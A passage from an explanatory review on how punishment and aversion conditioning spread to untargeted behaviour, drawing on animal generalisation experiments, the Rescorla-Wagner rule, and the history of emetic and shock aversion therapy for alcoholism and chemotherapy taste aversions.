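Punishment could also reduce the second behaviour in other ways. A shock at the start of a meal may make the gerbil attack the bars instead of washing, which would also lower p. Or the gerbil may become frightened and wash less at any time, which would lower g. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by counting washing that follows eating separately from washing that doesn't. They can also close the food bin without giving any shocks. If washing falls just as much, the shocks are not needed to explain the drop.

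People have similar sequences of behaviour. Imagine a woman who smokes on her balcony each evening and then phones her sister. After a course of aversion therapy she smokes less and phones less, and her sister concludes that the treatment has made her withdrawn. But like the drinker who leaves his darts team, she might have phoned less whatever method she had used to quit. The loss still matters to her, and she can probably reverse it by choosing another time to call, though that would not help much if the treatment had made her afraid of the phone.

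### What the view means for a clinic

The narrow view applies only to punishers that depend on one response, which were the subject of Azrin and Holz's advice. Shock for self-injury can meet that condition. Roberts's injections and the pairing of pictures with unavoidable shock did not, so evidence that they suppressed other behaviour would not refute the view.

Where a shock depends on self-injury and follows it at once, other behaviour may be disrupted in the first sessions but should then recover. One alternative should increase, most likely something the person already does often, while activities that usually followed the self-injury, such as being comforted by a nurse, should become rarer. The increase may be welcome, and clinicians have reported beneficial side effects, but Dunham's rules do not predict that the alternative will be healthy; his gerbils bit the floor. A boy who stops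 hitting his head might play more, or he might scratch his arms if he already scratches often and is not shocked for it. Staff would therefore do well to give him something better to do before the shocks begin.

Punishment that suppresses behaviour in one setting may also increase it in another. Brethower and Reynolds's pigeons pecked more in the safe condition, so a boy who gets shocks at school might injure himself more at home, at least at first. If people behave as Crosbie and colleagues found, this increase should shrink as the punishment continues, and a decrease at home is at least as likely. A school that kept no records from home would miss either change.

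The strongest evidence against the view would be a lasting fall in behaviour that neither resembles the self-injury nor usually follows it, when the shocks depend only on the self-injury. For example, the view would have no obvious explanation if the boy used to hum while he drew and, after two months, still hummed less although he drew as much as before. It would also count against the view if the same number of shocks at random times reduced self-injury just as much, since the shocks would then not need to depend on the response. A few quiet days at the start would be weak evidence, because Dunham's gerbils were also disrupted early on before most of their behaviour returned.

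## The view that suppression follows what the learner can tell apart

On a third view of punishment, suppression should spread widely unless the learner has found, and uses, a difference between the occasions that bring the punisher and those that don't. A dog scolded for climbing on the new sofa may stop climbing on the old one too. If its owner lets it lie on the old sofa and scolds it only on the new one, it will probably learn the difference. Discrimination training supplies such a difference by following one stimulus with the unpleasant event and a similar one with nothing.

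The view can accommodate both Estes's frightened rats and Dunham's gerbils. That is attractive, but it also makes the view harder to refute.

### Pigeons with and without a comparison

Honig and Slivka (1964), in *Stimulus generalization of the effects of punishment*, trained three pigeons to peck a key that lit up in seven colours, from blue-green (490 nanometres) to orange (610), in random order. Once the birds pecked equally at all seven, the researchers began to give them brief shocks for pecking at the middle colour, a green of 550 nanometres. Pecks at every colour still earned food. At first the birds pecked more slowly at a broad range of colours. As the sessions went on, pecking recovered most at the colours least like the green, so the generalisation gradient grew steeper. After the shocks ended, pecking recovered at every colour, and two of the three birds went back to pecking equally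 at all of them.

The six other colours were safe comparisons, and each peck at them gave the birds evidence that only the green was dangerous. Doughty and colleagues nevertheless counted the experiment as ambiguous. Only one of the three pigeons slowed down because of the colour itself, and the experiment had no comparison with shocks that came regardless of pecking. The lack of that comparison is a stronger objection for the green than for its neighbours, because no shock ever followed a peck at the neighbouring colours. A bird that slowed down there was responding to the colour or was still upset by an earlier shock.

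Honig (1966), in *The role of discrimination training in the generalization of punishment*, first trained birds to peck equally at three parallel lines shown at various angles. He then shocked one group for pecking at vertical lines but also gave it periods without lines, when pecking was safe. Two other groups got shocks without this contrast. While the birds were recovering from the punishment, he tested them with lines at other angles. The group trained with the contrast pecked least at the vertical lines and more at the others, in an orderly curve. In the other two groups, the angle of the lines made no difference.

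Pigeons can evidently see the difference between a vertical line and a sloping one, because the first group used it. The other groups had the same eyesight and received the same shocks. So it isn't enough for the learner to be able to tell two things apart in principle.

### People who lost points

Later researchers had trouble producing such gradients in people. O'Donnell and Crosbie (1998), in *Punishment generalization gradients with humans*, used ten horizontal lines of different lengths, with neighbouring lengths too similar for people to tell apart. Participants lost points for every response they made while one particular line was present. When the researchers tested the other nine lines, they found no gradient.

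O'Donnell (1997), in *Stimulus control of human punished behavior*, suspected that the participants were ignoring the lines because they could learn all they needed from losing points. Someone who responds once and loses points can stop until the next period, whatever the length of the line. She tested this in five experiments. The first used only rewards and produced a gradient, so the lines themselves were not the problem. In the next two, she delivered the losses at the end of each period or only now and then, and again found no gradient. The last two used ordinary discrimination training, and a gradient appeared only when she deducted the points at the end of the whole session. Participants could then use only the length of the line to tell when responding would lose them points.

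O'Donnell, Crosbie and colleagues (2000), in *Stimulus control and generalization of point-loss punishment with humans*, used this method in two further experiments. Participants earned points, exchangeable for money, at equal rates with a safe line and a costly line, but responded less with the costly one. In the first experiment, the costly line was in the middle of a range of ten lines and the safe line was near one end. Everyone responded least around the costly line and more towards the safe end.

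People might have been responding most to the line they knew was safe and less to lines unlike it, in which case the gradient had nothing to do with punishment. The second experiment tested this by adding more lines beyond the safe one. If similarity to the safe line explained the gradient, responding should have dropped again at the far end. It didn't, which supports the explanation in terms of punishment.

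The series also shows that providing a comparison isn't enough when the learner has an easier way of telling the occasions apart. Weisman's pigeons fit this pattern, since they relied on the shock instead of the white line provided as a warning. Doughty and colleagues conclude that if a patient's behaviour in a clinic slows only after the first punisher, bringing the clinic's other signals into the patient's home will not reduce the behaviour there.

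### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule in 1972 that makes the view more exact. It describes how a cue's strength changes on each trial:

change in V = αβ(λ − ΣV)

- V is the strength of one cue, meaning how far that cue leads the learner to expect the unpleasant event.
- α, from 0 to 1, is how noticeable the cue is.
- β, also from 0 to 1, is a learning rate that depends on the unpleasant event.
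- λ is the total expectation that the outcome can support. Here it is 1 when the unpleasant event occurs and 0 when it doesn't.
- ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

The term in brackets is the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. The expectation is the combined strength of all the cues present, so learning stops when that sum equals λ, even if each cue on its own is still weak.

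Geoffrey Roberts always got his whisky in a tumbler. The whisky is the target cue and the tumbler is its harmless companion. Suppose they are equally noticeable, with αβ = 0.3 for each. (The rest of the ward is left out for simplicity.) On the first trial neither has any strength, so each gains 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30. On the second, their sum is 0.60, so each gains 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 and reaches 0.42. On the third, their sum is 0.84, so each gains 0.048 and reaches 0.468. Both continue to rise towards 0.50.

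The tumbler alone now produces half the full expectation of sickness. By Estes's 1967 formula, in which an expectation a of something painful multiplies a response by 1 − a, Roberts would drink half as much of anything served in a tumbler. But whisky is a weaker cue than the hospital would like. If it had been the only cue, the expectation it produced would have reached 0.30, 0.51 and 0.657 on the same three trials and continued towards 1. The suppression is therefore both too wide and too weak, since Roberts hesitates over water in a tumbler and is only half deterred by whisky in another vessel.

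Now suppose the staff also hand him the tumbler without whisky and without the injection. On the first such trial the expectation is 0.50 and λ is 0, so the tumbler loses 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15 and falls to 0.35. When tumbler and whisky next occur together before the sickness, their sum is only 0.85. Each therefore gains 0.045, which leaves the whisky at 0.545 and the tumbler at 0.395. If one trial of each kind makes a round, the strengths develop like this:

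| Rounds completed | Whisky (target) | Tumbler (companion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.10 |

The whisky's strength approaches 1 and the tumbler's approaches 0, but slowly, because the tumbler regains some strength each time it appears with whisky. A hospital might serve soft drinks in the tumbler between treatments, and developers can likewise mix harmless requests into a language model's training.

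A more noticeable companion cue gains a larger share of the strength. If αβ is 0.6 for the tumbler and still 0.3 for the whisky, the tumbler reaches 0.60 on the first trial and ends at two thirds, while the whisky ends at one third. The harmless tumbler then suppresses drinking twice as strongly as the whisky. With safe trials, the tumbler still ends at 0 and the whisky at 1, but they get there faster because a noticeable cue also loses strength quickly when nothing follows it.

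The rule also explains blocking. Once a light fully predicts shock, ΣV is already 1 when a tone is added, so the tone gains no associative strength. A signal can also compete with the animal's own action. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note in their review that a tone placed between a lever press and its shock can slow the rat's learning not to press.

Honig's flat gradients are harder to explain. A pecking key with vertical lines can be treated as three cues: the background, lines of any kind, and verticality. If all three are equally noticeable, each gets a third of the strength when there is no safe comparison. Vertical lines then have a total strength of 1 and sloping lines two thirds, a difference Honig did not find. The rule gives an almost flat curve only if the background is much more noticeable than the other cues. If it is eight times as noticeable as each of them, it gets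 0.8 and they get 0.1 each, so sloping lines total 0.9. Adding safe periods without lines would reduce the background to 0 and raise the other two to 0.5 each, so sloping lines would have half the strength of vertical ones. These predictions match Honig's result well, but nobody had measured how noticeable the background was to a pigeon.

### Words and categories

People also group things by meaning. In 1954 the psychologists Lacey and Smith had people say whatever came to mind after each word on a list, and gave them a shock after one of the words, such as "cow". Their hearts began to react to other farm words, even in people who could not say which word had brought the shock. "Tractor" neither looks nor sounds like "cow", so the reaction must have spread through what the participants knew about farms.

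The spread also affects what people say they like. In *Positive and negative attitudinal affect established by classical conditioning*, Zanna, Kiesler and Pilkonis (1970) paired some adjectives with the start of a shock and others with its end. Participants then rated the adjectives paired with the start more negatively and those paired with the end more positively, and their ratings of words similar in meaning changed too. These changes were much stronger in participants whose bodily reactions showed conditioning.

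Words can be similar in meaning in several ways, and these need not all produce spread. Jean Judson Smith's thesis, *Semantic generalization as a function of connotative similarity*, compared two, connotation and association. Psychologists measure connotation by having people rate words on scales such as good to bad. Association is how often people answer one word with another, as many answer "table" with "chair". Smith found no relation between connotation and the spread, but the spread may have followed association. She also thought that people who noticed the signal might generalise more, so awareness does not necessarily keep suppression narrow.

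Later experiments used whole categories. *Words putting pain in motion* describes one in which some members of a category, such as types of tools, were paired with pain, and people then showed more fear of other members that had never been paired with it. Tools also resemble each other in material and shape, which is a drawback of using real categories in research. Experimenters can avoid this by building categories from nonsense words or abstract shapes. A participant sees one shape, picks another from a set and learns whether the choice was "correct". After enough trials, the shapes form groups based only on the feedback.

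*Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* reports an experiment with two such groups. Participants repeatedly got a shock with one shape from the first group and no shock with a shape from the second. They then expected shocks and sweated more when they saw any member of the first group. When the experimenters repeatedly showed the shocked shape without a shock, participants' expectations of shock fell for the whole group. Showing a different member without a shock reduced the reaction to the original shape less than showing the original shape itself.

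The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain this if each shape has one feature it shares with its group and one of its own. After the shocks, both features of the shocked shape have a strength of 0.5. Showing that shape without shock reduces both to 0, which makes the whole group safe. Showing another member reduces only the shared feature, so the shocked shape's own feature stays at 0.5. On this reasoning, a man whom doctors had made sick with whisky would not lose his aversion to it by drinking brandy without getting sick.

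*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* sets out to separate two reasons a person may fear a harmless thing. The person may mistake it for the dangerous thing, or may recognise that it is different but expect similar things to have similar consequences. For example, someone who got food poisoning at one branch of a restaurant chain may avoid all the branches, even though they know the branches are different places. To study the second reason, researchers need harmless stimuli that people can tell from the dangerous one. *Value generalization in human avoidance learning* describes one way to make them. Researchers tested how well each participant could tell shapes apart on the first day, then made harmless shapes that the participant could distinguish from the dangerous ones with 75% reliability.

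Research on trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious, attributes the wider spread in anxious people to the second reason. If that is right, teaching them to see the difference would do little to narrow the spread. They would need evidence that the similar thing is safe, which the trials with the empty tumbler provide.

### Knowing the signal without knowing the act

The rule treats a tone, a lever and the learner's own movement as cues of the same kind. If they were, an animal that was good at learning about one should usually be good at learning about the others. The study of 48 rats with one punished and one safe lever provides a test, because a signal also warned the rats of each shock. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues found only one significant correlation between fear of the signal and avoidance of the punished lever. It occurred on the first day and was negative,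 meaning that rats that feared the signal more tended to avoid the lever less.

Suppression on the two levers was closely related at first, but over six sessions pressing recovered on the safe lever and stayed low on the punished one. A statistical analysis also distinguished an early fear of the box, which affected both levers, from a later fear of the signal. The rule predicts this order because the box is an accompanying cue that is often present without shock.

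In the human version of the task, the two responses were clicks on two planets. Clicking the punished planet sometimes brought a hostile spaceship, which was the warning signal, and clicking the safe planet sometimes brought a harmless ship. By the end, 43 of the 135 participants strongly preferred the safe planet and 92 had no significant preference. *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* reports that both groups disliked the attacks equally and correctly attributed them to the hostile ship. Yet the 92 kept clicking on the punished planet, and on average they made no significant gain in points during the punishment phase.

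The ships were hard to connect with the clicks, because only one click in five brought a ship, and it appeared a second and a half later. A quicker and more reliable penalty might have helped many of the 92. Even so, "what the learner can tell apart" cannot be a single ability, because someone may tell two signals apart perfectly and be unable to tell two acts apart.

Brain damage can also separate the two. In *Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Regulates Instrumental Conditioned Punishment, but not Pavlovian Conditioned Fear*, Ma, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues (2020) destroyed part of the frontal cortex in some of 32 rats and gave the others sham surgery. All the rats then had five days with two levers that both gave food, one of which also produced a ten-second signal ending in shock. Only the rats with sham surgery learned to avoid that lever, but both groups pressed less while the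 signal was on.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained 40 rats before the surgery. The rats with lesions could still relearn which lever to avoid, but in a test without shocks they stopped avoiding it sooner than the others. The damage therefore interfered more with learning the connection for the first time than with relearning it.

One could explain these results without two kinds of learning. The warning tone is present when the rat responds to it, but a rat choosing a lever must remember what the lever does. Ma and colleagues had found earlier, using food, that rats without this brain region have trouble inferring consequences they can't observe. So the lesion may have impaired memory for absent outcomes, with no effect specific to punishment. On either explanation, a rat can be properly frightened by the signal for shock and still fail to avoid the act that produces it.

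### From the bar to the movement

If the learner's own movement counts as a cue, it competes with the object it acts on. In *Comparisons of Stimulus Learning and Response Learning in a Punishment Situation*, Bolles, Holtz and colleagues (1980) gave rats a single bar that they could press or pull, with food for alternating between the two. They shocked half of the rats for every tenth press and the other half for every tenth pull. Both movements quickly became less frequent, but the unpunished one later returned to its baseline while the punished one stayed suppressed. When the researchers shocked every fourth response, the two movements differed from the start, but when they shocked every 25th, the movements diverged only on the second day.

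In the third experiment, rats could press or lift each of two bars. A rat that got shocks for lifting the left bar stopped both lifting and pressing it, but went on using the right bar in both ways. Suppression spread to the other movement on the same bar but hardly at all to the same movement on the other bar. In the last experiment, the researchers changed from shocking every response to shocking every tenth. Some rats got shocks for anything they did to one bar, and others for one movement on either bar. The rats generally learned quickly about the bars and then more slowly about the movements.

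A rat that gets a shock at every lift may stop using the bar before it learns that pressing is safe. With a shock at every tenth lift, it keeps using the bar and has more chances to learn this. If this explains the results, following Azrin and Holz's advice to punish every response may stop the target behaviour fastest but leave the wider suppression in place, because the animal never makes the safe movement and so never learns that it is safe.

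Movements that differ more are presumably easier to tell apart. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for food and also licked a water spout a great deal. Shocks for licking suppressed licking but left lever pressing largely unaffected, and shocks for pressing suppressed pressing but left licking unaffected. The two acts involved different body parts and different objects, so the rats had several ways to tell them apart.

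### Results that do not fit

Some gradients appear without a safe comparison. *Generalization of fear learning is shaped by inhibitory sensory processing in mice* describes mice that got ten mild shocks a day for three days in a chamber with one smell. In a different chamber, they were most immobile with that smell, less so with a chemically similar one, and least with a dissimilar one. Their training had not shown them that any other smell was safe. Their home cages, which had neither that smell nor shocks, could count as a comparison, but Honig's pigeons also had home cages, and two groups of them had flat gradients. It seems more likely that some differences, such as those between smells for mice, narrow the spread without any training, while others have to be learned.

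An animal that learns that high tones are dangerous and low ones safe might well be most frightened by a tone even higher than the one paired with shock. Hoffman and Fleshler (1964), in *Stimulus aspects of aversive controls*, played pigeons a tone that ended in unavoidable shock, and gave some of them a second tone that never did. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, the safe tone made the gradient of suppression across tones lopsided but did not move its peak. The birds had apparently learned more about the two particular tones than about whether higher or lower tones were more dangerous.

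Punishment contrast is a more serious problem. Brethower and Reynolds's pigeons pecked above their original level in the safe condition, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule does not predict. Suppose a box is always present, a red light marks periods with shock and a green light marks safe periods. Under the rule, the expectation of shock under the green light first rises, because the box has become associated with shock, and then returns to zero. Pecking in the safe periods should therefore dip and recover, but never exceed its original level, because the expectation can't fall below zero. Dunham could explain the increased pecking by assuming that animals do more of whatever keeps them free of shock, but that is a separate principle about the reward of safety.

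The most recent evidence concerns the difference between cues and acts. Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, gave eight mice one lever for five minutes, with food and a shock for every eighth press. They then swapped in a second lever for five minutes and replayed the shocks at the same times, whatever the mouse was doing. Both levers came with the same number of shocks in the same box, so if the sight of a lever paired with shock were enough to suppress pressing, the mice should have avoided both. Over three days, they pressed the first lever less and less but did not press the second any less.

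Counting the press itself as a cue explains only why pressing fell on the first lever. The mice also had to attribute the shocks they received while the second lever was available to something, and by the rule those shocks should have made that lever or the box frightening. Perhaps the shocks were too few and too mild. A mouse that pressed twelve times a minute would have received about seven in the first five minutes, and fewer once it slowed down. Stronger or more frequent shocks might have produced the general suppression that Estes found.

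Signals for fear and signals for punishment do not block each other, as noted earlier, which raises the same difficulty. If both kinds of signal drew on one total expectation of shock, as the single sum in the rule implies, learning about one should prevent learning about the other. Since it doesn't, the learner must keep at least two separate expectations, one based on which events precede shock and one based on what an act will bring. The rule could apply within each.

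The fall to zero in the tumbler example is also too optimistic. In the rule, a cue that has lost its strength is as harmless as one that never had any. But *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes how fear that has disappeared in one place returns when the animal meets the cue in another. The places in such experiments can differ in smell, walls or the spacing of the bars on the floor. If Roberts had learned on the ward that an empty tumbler was safe, he might still have felt sick at the sight of one in his kitchen. Removing this kind of collateral suppression would require safe trials in more than one setting. The same review notes that exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear until the fear subsides, works less well after a change of setting.

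The main practical difficulty is knowing which cues the learner is using. Nearly any pattern of spread can be explained afterwards by choosing suitable features and deciding how noticeable each one is, as the calculation for Honig's pigeons shows. Predicting the pattern requires identifying the cues beforehand. A clinician could show a patient the tumbler without whisky, the whisky in a cup and an unrelated drink in a mug, and record the reaction to each after every few treatments. If the patient refused the mug as firmly as the whisky despite many safe drinks from it, that would be strong evidence against the view.

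## How far aversion spread between drinks in alcohol treatment

Hospitals that treated drinkers with nausea unintentionally ran a rough version of this test. They paired nausea with certain drinks, then sent patients home, where they encountered many others. The doctors wanted the aversion to spread from whisky to beer but not to lemonade, so it could spread too little or too far.

### A session at the Shadel hospital

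Charles Shadel, a Seattle chiropractor, began offering emetic treatment in 1935, according to Filter's *The Story of Aversion Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder*. The same year he hired a doctor, Walter Voegtlin, who later published the procedure and tracked the patients. Costello's *An Evaluation of Aversion and LSD Therapy in the Treatment of Alcoholism* (1969) describes how Voegtlin and his colleague Frederick Lemere ran a session.

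Staff took the patient to a quiet, dim room with spotlights on an array of bottles and a chair with a large vomiting bowl attached. They injected emetine to cause nausea, ephedrine to maintain blood pressure, and pilocarpine to cause sweating and salivation. The patient then drank more emetine in about ten ounces of salt water, which irritated the stomach and provided fluid to vomit.

The patient was given alcohol only when he was on the verge of vomiting. Staff encouraged him to swirl it around his mouth and to smell and taste it. Even a small drink brought on nausea in less than a minute, and he usually vomited within another couple of minutes. Over the course of treatment, he tried all kinds of wines and spirits.

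Timing the drinks took skill. Boland (1974), in *Lithium Aversion Treatments with Alcoholics*, quotes Voegtlin and his colleagues as saying that emetine nausea usually began after two to eight minutes and that the first drink had to come at exactly that moment. They wanted technicians to take part in several hundred sessions before running one themselves. Boland had found that rats formed a much stronger aversion to a sweet solution when they drank it half an hour before a nauseating drug than half an hour after. In another experiment he cites, rats that ate near the peak of their sickness came to like the food more, perhaps because they connected it with getting better. A badly timed whisky could therefore make a patient like whisky more.

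By the 2010s the hospital was using ipecac, a plant extract whose main active ingredient is emetine. *The Neurobiological Mechanism of Chemical Aversion (Emetic) Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder* describes five sessions, one every other day, with overnight booster visits 30 and 90 days after discharge. The hospital closed in June 2022. It was the last in the United States to offer the treatment, according to Filter.

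Other hospitals copied the method but sometimes chose different drinks. *Characteristics of the abstaining and relapsing groups of conditioned reflex (response) therapy* (Rudkin, 1959) describes treatment at the Washingtonian Hospital in Boston, where the first series lasted eight to ten days and patients returned for about six one-day boosters over the following year. Doctors usually gave a patient the type of drink he was used to, such as scotch or rye. They relied on the aversion spreading to other drinks, whereas the Seattle staff tried to create it for one drink after another.

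### Soft drinks between sessions

Lemere and Voegtlin also worried that aversion would spread too far. Their two-page paper on the "specificity of conditioning" against alcoholism appeared in California and Western Medicine in December 1940. As a precaution, according to Costello, they let patients have soft drinks freely between sessions so that any unwanted aversion to things resembling the bottle of liquor would fade. The soft drinks in effect served as the safe trials of discrimination training.

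The hospital's results do not show whether the precaution was necessary. Lemere and Voegtlin reported on 4,096 patients over 13 years, of whom 44% had not drunk alcohol since their first treatment, but abstinence from alcohol does not measure whether patients also avoided harmless drinks. The figures also do not show that aversion spread from one alcoholic drink to another, because the staff had made patients sick with so many kinds. To test the precaution, the hospital would have had to withhold soft drinks from some patients and then offer every patient a harmless drink.

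A doctor named Hsu included nonalcoholic drinks in the treatment itself, though he used electric shock instead of nausea. His patients received a tray with six one-ounce cups of beer, wine, whisky, milk, water and fruit juice, and drank them in any order. A few seconds after a patient swallowed an alcoholic drink, Hsu gave a 30-second shock to the head. He gave no shock for milk, water or juice. Patients could leave one cup on the fourth day and two on the fifth, so they still had to drink at least one of the three alcoholic drinks.

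This gave patients an unusually clear contrast, because the cups, the room and the act of swallowing were the same throughout. But only 24 of 40 patients finished the first five days, and Costello complains that Hsu gave no data on the effect on their alcoholism. We can't tell whether those who finished still enjoyed milk, or whether they refused gin, which was not among the drinks on the tray.

### Ten patients who gave up only whisky

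The best-known case of aversion failing to spread between drinks comes from Belfast. In *Partial failure of generalization in alcoholism following aversion therapy* (1967), Quinn and Henbest described ten patients who had aversion therapy with whisky. All ten then avoided whisky, eight of them for more than a year, but they went on drinking other alcohol. Quinn and Henbest inferred that the patients had become averse to the sight, smell and taste of whisky, but not to the idea of alcohol.

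Quinn and Henbest described these ten patients because their aversion had failed to generalise, so the report shows that this can happen but not how often. Ten patients who switched drinks would be half of a treated group of 20, but only one in 20 of a group of 200. Patients who gave up all alcohol, or who gave up whisky and lemonade together, would not have been among the ten.

The inference about ideas is also less certain than the result. A patient might have drunk beer despite some disgust because he wanted alcohol and beer was the least unpleasant way to get it. Doctors could have checked this by offering him brandy and beer. He should have disliked the brandy more if his aversion was to flavour, and both about equally if it was to the idea of alcohol.

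Boland calls conditioning patients only to their favourite drink unsuccessful, and compares the Belfast result with experiments in which animals avoided only the flavour they had consumed before becoming sick. His own treatment shows how difficult it was to overcome this specificity. He gave 15 men in Newfoundland lithium carbonate, which causes nausea in large single doses, over an average of six sessions. Eleven developed clear aversions to alcohol. The men usually volunteered that the wines and spirits from earlier sessions now smelled and tasted extremely unpleasant, but they said this least often about beer. Two men who were resistant to lithium sickness and later relapsed reported aversions to wines and spirits but not to beer.

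Relapses typically began with beer. Six men relapsed within five months of leaving the hospital, and all six reported repeated nausea and vomiting when they started drinking again. One said it took him three days of dogged drinking to break down the aversion. So the treatment had some effect on beer, and "the aversion did not spread to beer" may be too strong for some cases. Boland attributed the weakness of beer aversions mainly to beer's mild flavour, and added that most of his patients knew beer better than any other drink. He proposed giving beer more sessions of its own.

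### Why nausea attaches to flavours

If any cue that comes before sickness could become unpleasant, the glass and the ward should have been as much of a problem as the other drinks. Experiments on rats suggest that they were not. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats water sweetened with saccharin from a tube that set off a light and a click at every lick. They made some rats sick with X-rays or a drug and shocked others on the feet. Then they tested the taste separately from the light and click, and Boland summarises what the rats avoided:

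| What followed drinking | Sweet water | Water with light and click |
|---|---|---|
| Sickness | avoided | not avoided |
| Shock | not avoided | avoided |

Both groups had tasted the same water and heard the same click, but each connected a different cue with its consequence. Garcia and Koelling argued that natural selection favours animals that link flavours with the after-effects of eating, since food poisoning depends more on what an animal ate than on what it heard. Rats can make this link even when sickness begins several hours after the meal, whereas with shock, a delay of more than a few seconds usually prevents learning.

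The tumbler example in the account of the Rescorla-Wagner rule therefore misrepresented nausea treatment, because it treated whisky and glass as equally noticeable. Patients associate sickness with the whisky much more readily than with the glass, so they are unlikely to go off water because it comes in a tumbler. For the same reason, the aversion should persist at home better than the effects of most punishment. Garcia and two colleagues found that rats shocked for drinking a flavoured liquid in an experimental chamber drank it again in their home cages. Rats that had become sick after drinking it avoided it in both places. Boland concluded that a hospital doesn't need to build a mock bar for its patients.

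Animals acquire stronger aversions to new flavours than to familiar ones. A rat that has drunk water all its life has good evidence that water is safe, but none about saccharin. A strong aversion to one flavour also weakens the aversion to others that the animal tasted before the same sickness. Boland therefore thought it would be a mistake to give a habitual beer and wine drinker an unfamiliar whisky along with his usual drinks. The drinker would come to find the whisky disgusting, but would acquire only a weak aversion to the beer, which he was far more likely to buy.

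Boland's solution was to begin with the drinks a patient liked least and introduce the favourites later, when the patient already found liquor distasteful. The final two sessions used the whole range. He also treated patients before breakfast, in case the flavour of toothpaste, mouthwash or fruit juice competed with the alcohol. This precaution should also have made patients less likely to develop an aversion to the juice.

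Familiarity may also help to explain why an ordinary drinker who vomits after a party doesn't usually stop drinking, since the one bad night follows many enjoyable ones. Filter's explanation is that alcohol sedates the brain and blocks the learning. But Boland cites an experiment in which intoxicated animals still formed flavour aversions, so sedation can't be the whole explanation.

Knowing what causes the aversion seems to offer little protection against it. Boland told his patients how the conditioning worked and that he was using lithium to produce it. They swallowed the capsules themselves, and most still came to find whisky revolting.

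### Foods eaten before chemotherapy

Cancer treatment is the clearest clinical case of patients developing aversions to harmless things. Many chemotherapy drugs cause nausea, and patients often eat in the hours before treatment. Doctors do not intend to suppress any eating, so every food aversion that results is collateral.

Ilene Bernstein tested this in *Learned taste aversions in children receiving chemotherapy* (1978). She gave children an ice cream with an unusual flavour shortly before they received drugs that upset the stomach. One comparison group had the ice cream without such drugs, and another had the drugs without the ice cream. Some weeks later, she let the children choose between eating the ice cream and playing a game. About a fifth of those who had eaten it before the drugs chose the ice cream, compared with about two thirds or more of each comparison group.

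In the comparison groups, children who had received the drugs alone still wanted the ice cream, so chemotherapy had not simply spoiled their appetite. Those who had eaten the ice cream without the drugs also wanted it, so the flavour was not unpleasant in itself and they had not grown tired of it. A single pairing of ice cream and sickness was enough to produce the difference.

Bernstein and her colleague Broberg later used the competition between flavours to prevent aversions to ordinary food. In *Candy as a scapegoat in the prevention of food aversions in children receiving chemotherapy*, published in 1987, they gave children strongly flavoured sweets between a meal and the drugs. The children were later about twice as likely to eat some of the foods from that meal as they were without the sweets. Much of the aversion had apparently formed to the sweet instead, which matters less for a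 child's diet than an aversion to foods such as chicken and rice.

Boland wanted to keep this same competition out of his sessions. A strong new taste near the time of the sickness protects a child's dinner from aversion, but in an alcohol clinic it would protect the beer that the treatment is meant to make aversive. This may also have limited what the Shadel soft drinks could do. Drinking them between sessions gave patients evidence that they were safe, but an unfamiliar cordial served an hour before the emetic could have taken on some of the aversion intended for alcohol.

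### Reactions to harmless drinks

Few alcohol studies checked whether patients still liked other drinks. The most useful is *Pharmacological aversion treatment of alcohol dependence* (2001), which assessed 82 hospital patients before and after a ten-day course of emetic treatment. Afterwards the patients expected less pleasure and benefit from alcohol and were more confident that they could avoid drinking in tempting situations. The changes in their behaviour and heart rate were specific to alcoholic drinks.

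If the treatment had made patients wary of drinking in general, or if they had become used to the tests, their reactions to the other drinks should have changed too. Those reactions did not change, which is good evidence against a broad loss on average. A few patients could still have come to dislike cola, since an average can hide individual cases, as it did with the 48 rats.

The patients who had most often felt nauseous from alcohol before treatment appeared less susceptible to the conditioning. Perhaps earlier bouts of sickness had taught them that nausea passes and that the next drink is usually fine. Or perhaps people who form flavour aversions easily tend to stop drinking before they need hospital treatment, so the hospital's patients would mostly be people who form them less easily.

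Later research at Shadel adds little on this point. *The Neurobiological Mechanism of Chemical Aversion (Emetic) Therapy for Alcohol Use Disorder* followed 13 patients, whose average alcohol craving rating fell from 3.85 to zero after four sessions. During brain scans, they alternated between imagining their favourite drink and a pleasant scene without alcohol, such as a beach or a family dinner. After treatment, the scans showed less alcohol-related activity in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. A year later, nine of the 13 said they were still sober.

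There was no untreated group, and the patients also received counselling and lectures, so the results cannot be attributed to the emetic alone. The greater problem in judging whether aversion spread to harmless drinks is that the comparison scene was a beach, not a drink. If the patients had developed an aversion to every cold drink in a glass, their ratings of alcohol would have looked the same, and the difference between imagining scotch and imagining the sea might have too. A scene with a glass of iced tea would have been a better control.

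### Teaching the category with pictures

Whether people can learn an aversion to alcohol as a category is a separate question from whether emetic treatment usually produces one. Das, Lawn and Kamboj (2015), in *Rewriting the valuation and salience of alcohol-related stimuli via memory reconsolidation*, designed an experiment to encourage this broader aversion. Their 59 participants drank heavily and preferred beer, but had no diagnosis of alcohol use disorder. They saw four pictures of beer, each followed either by a disgusting photograph or by the instruction to drink a cup of very bitter liquid. Pictures of coffee and cola were followed only by neutral photographs.

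The researchers wanted participants to learn a general rule that beer leads to something disgusting and soft drinks do not, so they never paired the soft drinks with anything disgusting. They used several beers for the same reason. If only one picture had led to disgust, participants might have learned to dislike only that picture.

Ten minutes before this training, one group expected to drink a glass of beer but was told at the last moment to put it down. A second group drank the beer as expected, and a third drank orange juice. The surprise was meant to make old memories about beer temporarily easier to change. During the training, all three groups came to prefer the soft-drink pictures to the beer pictures. A week later, only the surprised group still rated alcohol significantly lower. The difference extended to new pictures of beer and to pictures of wine, although the training had not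 included wine.

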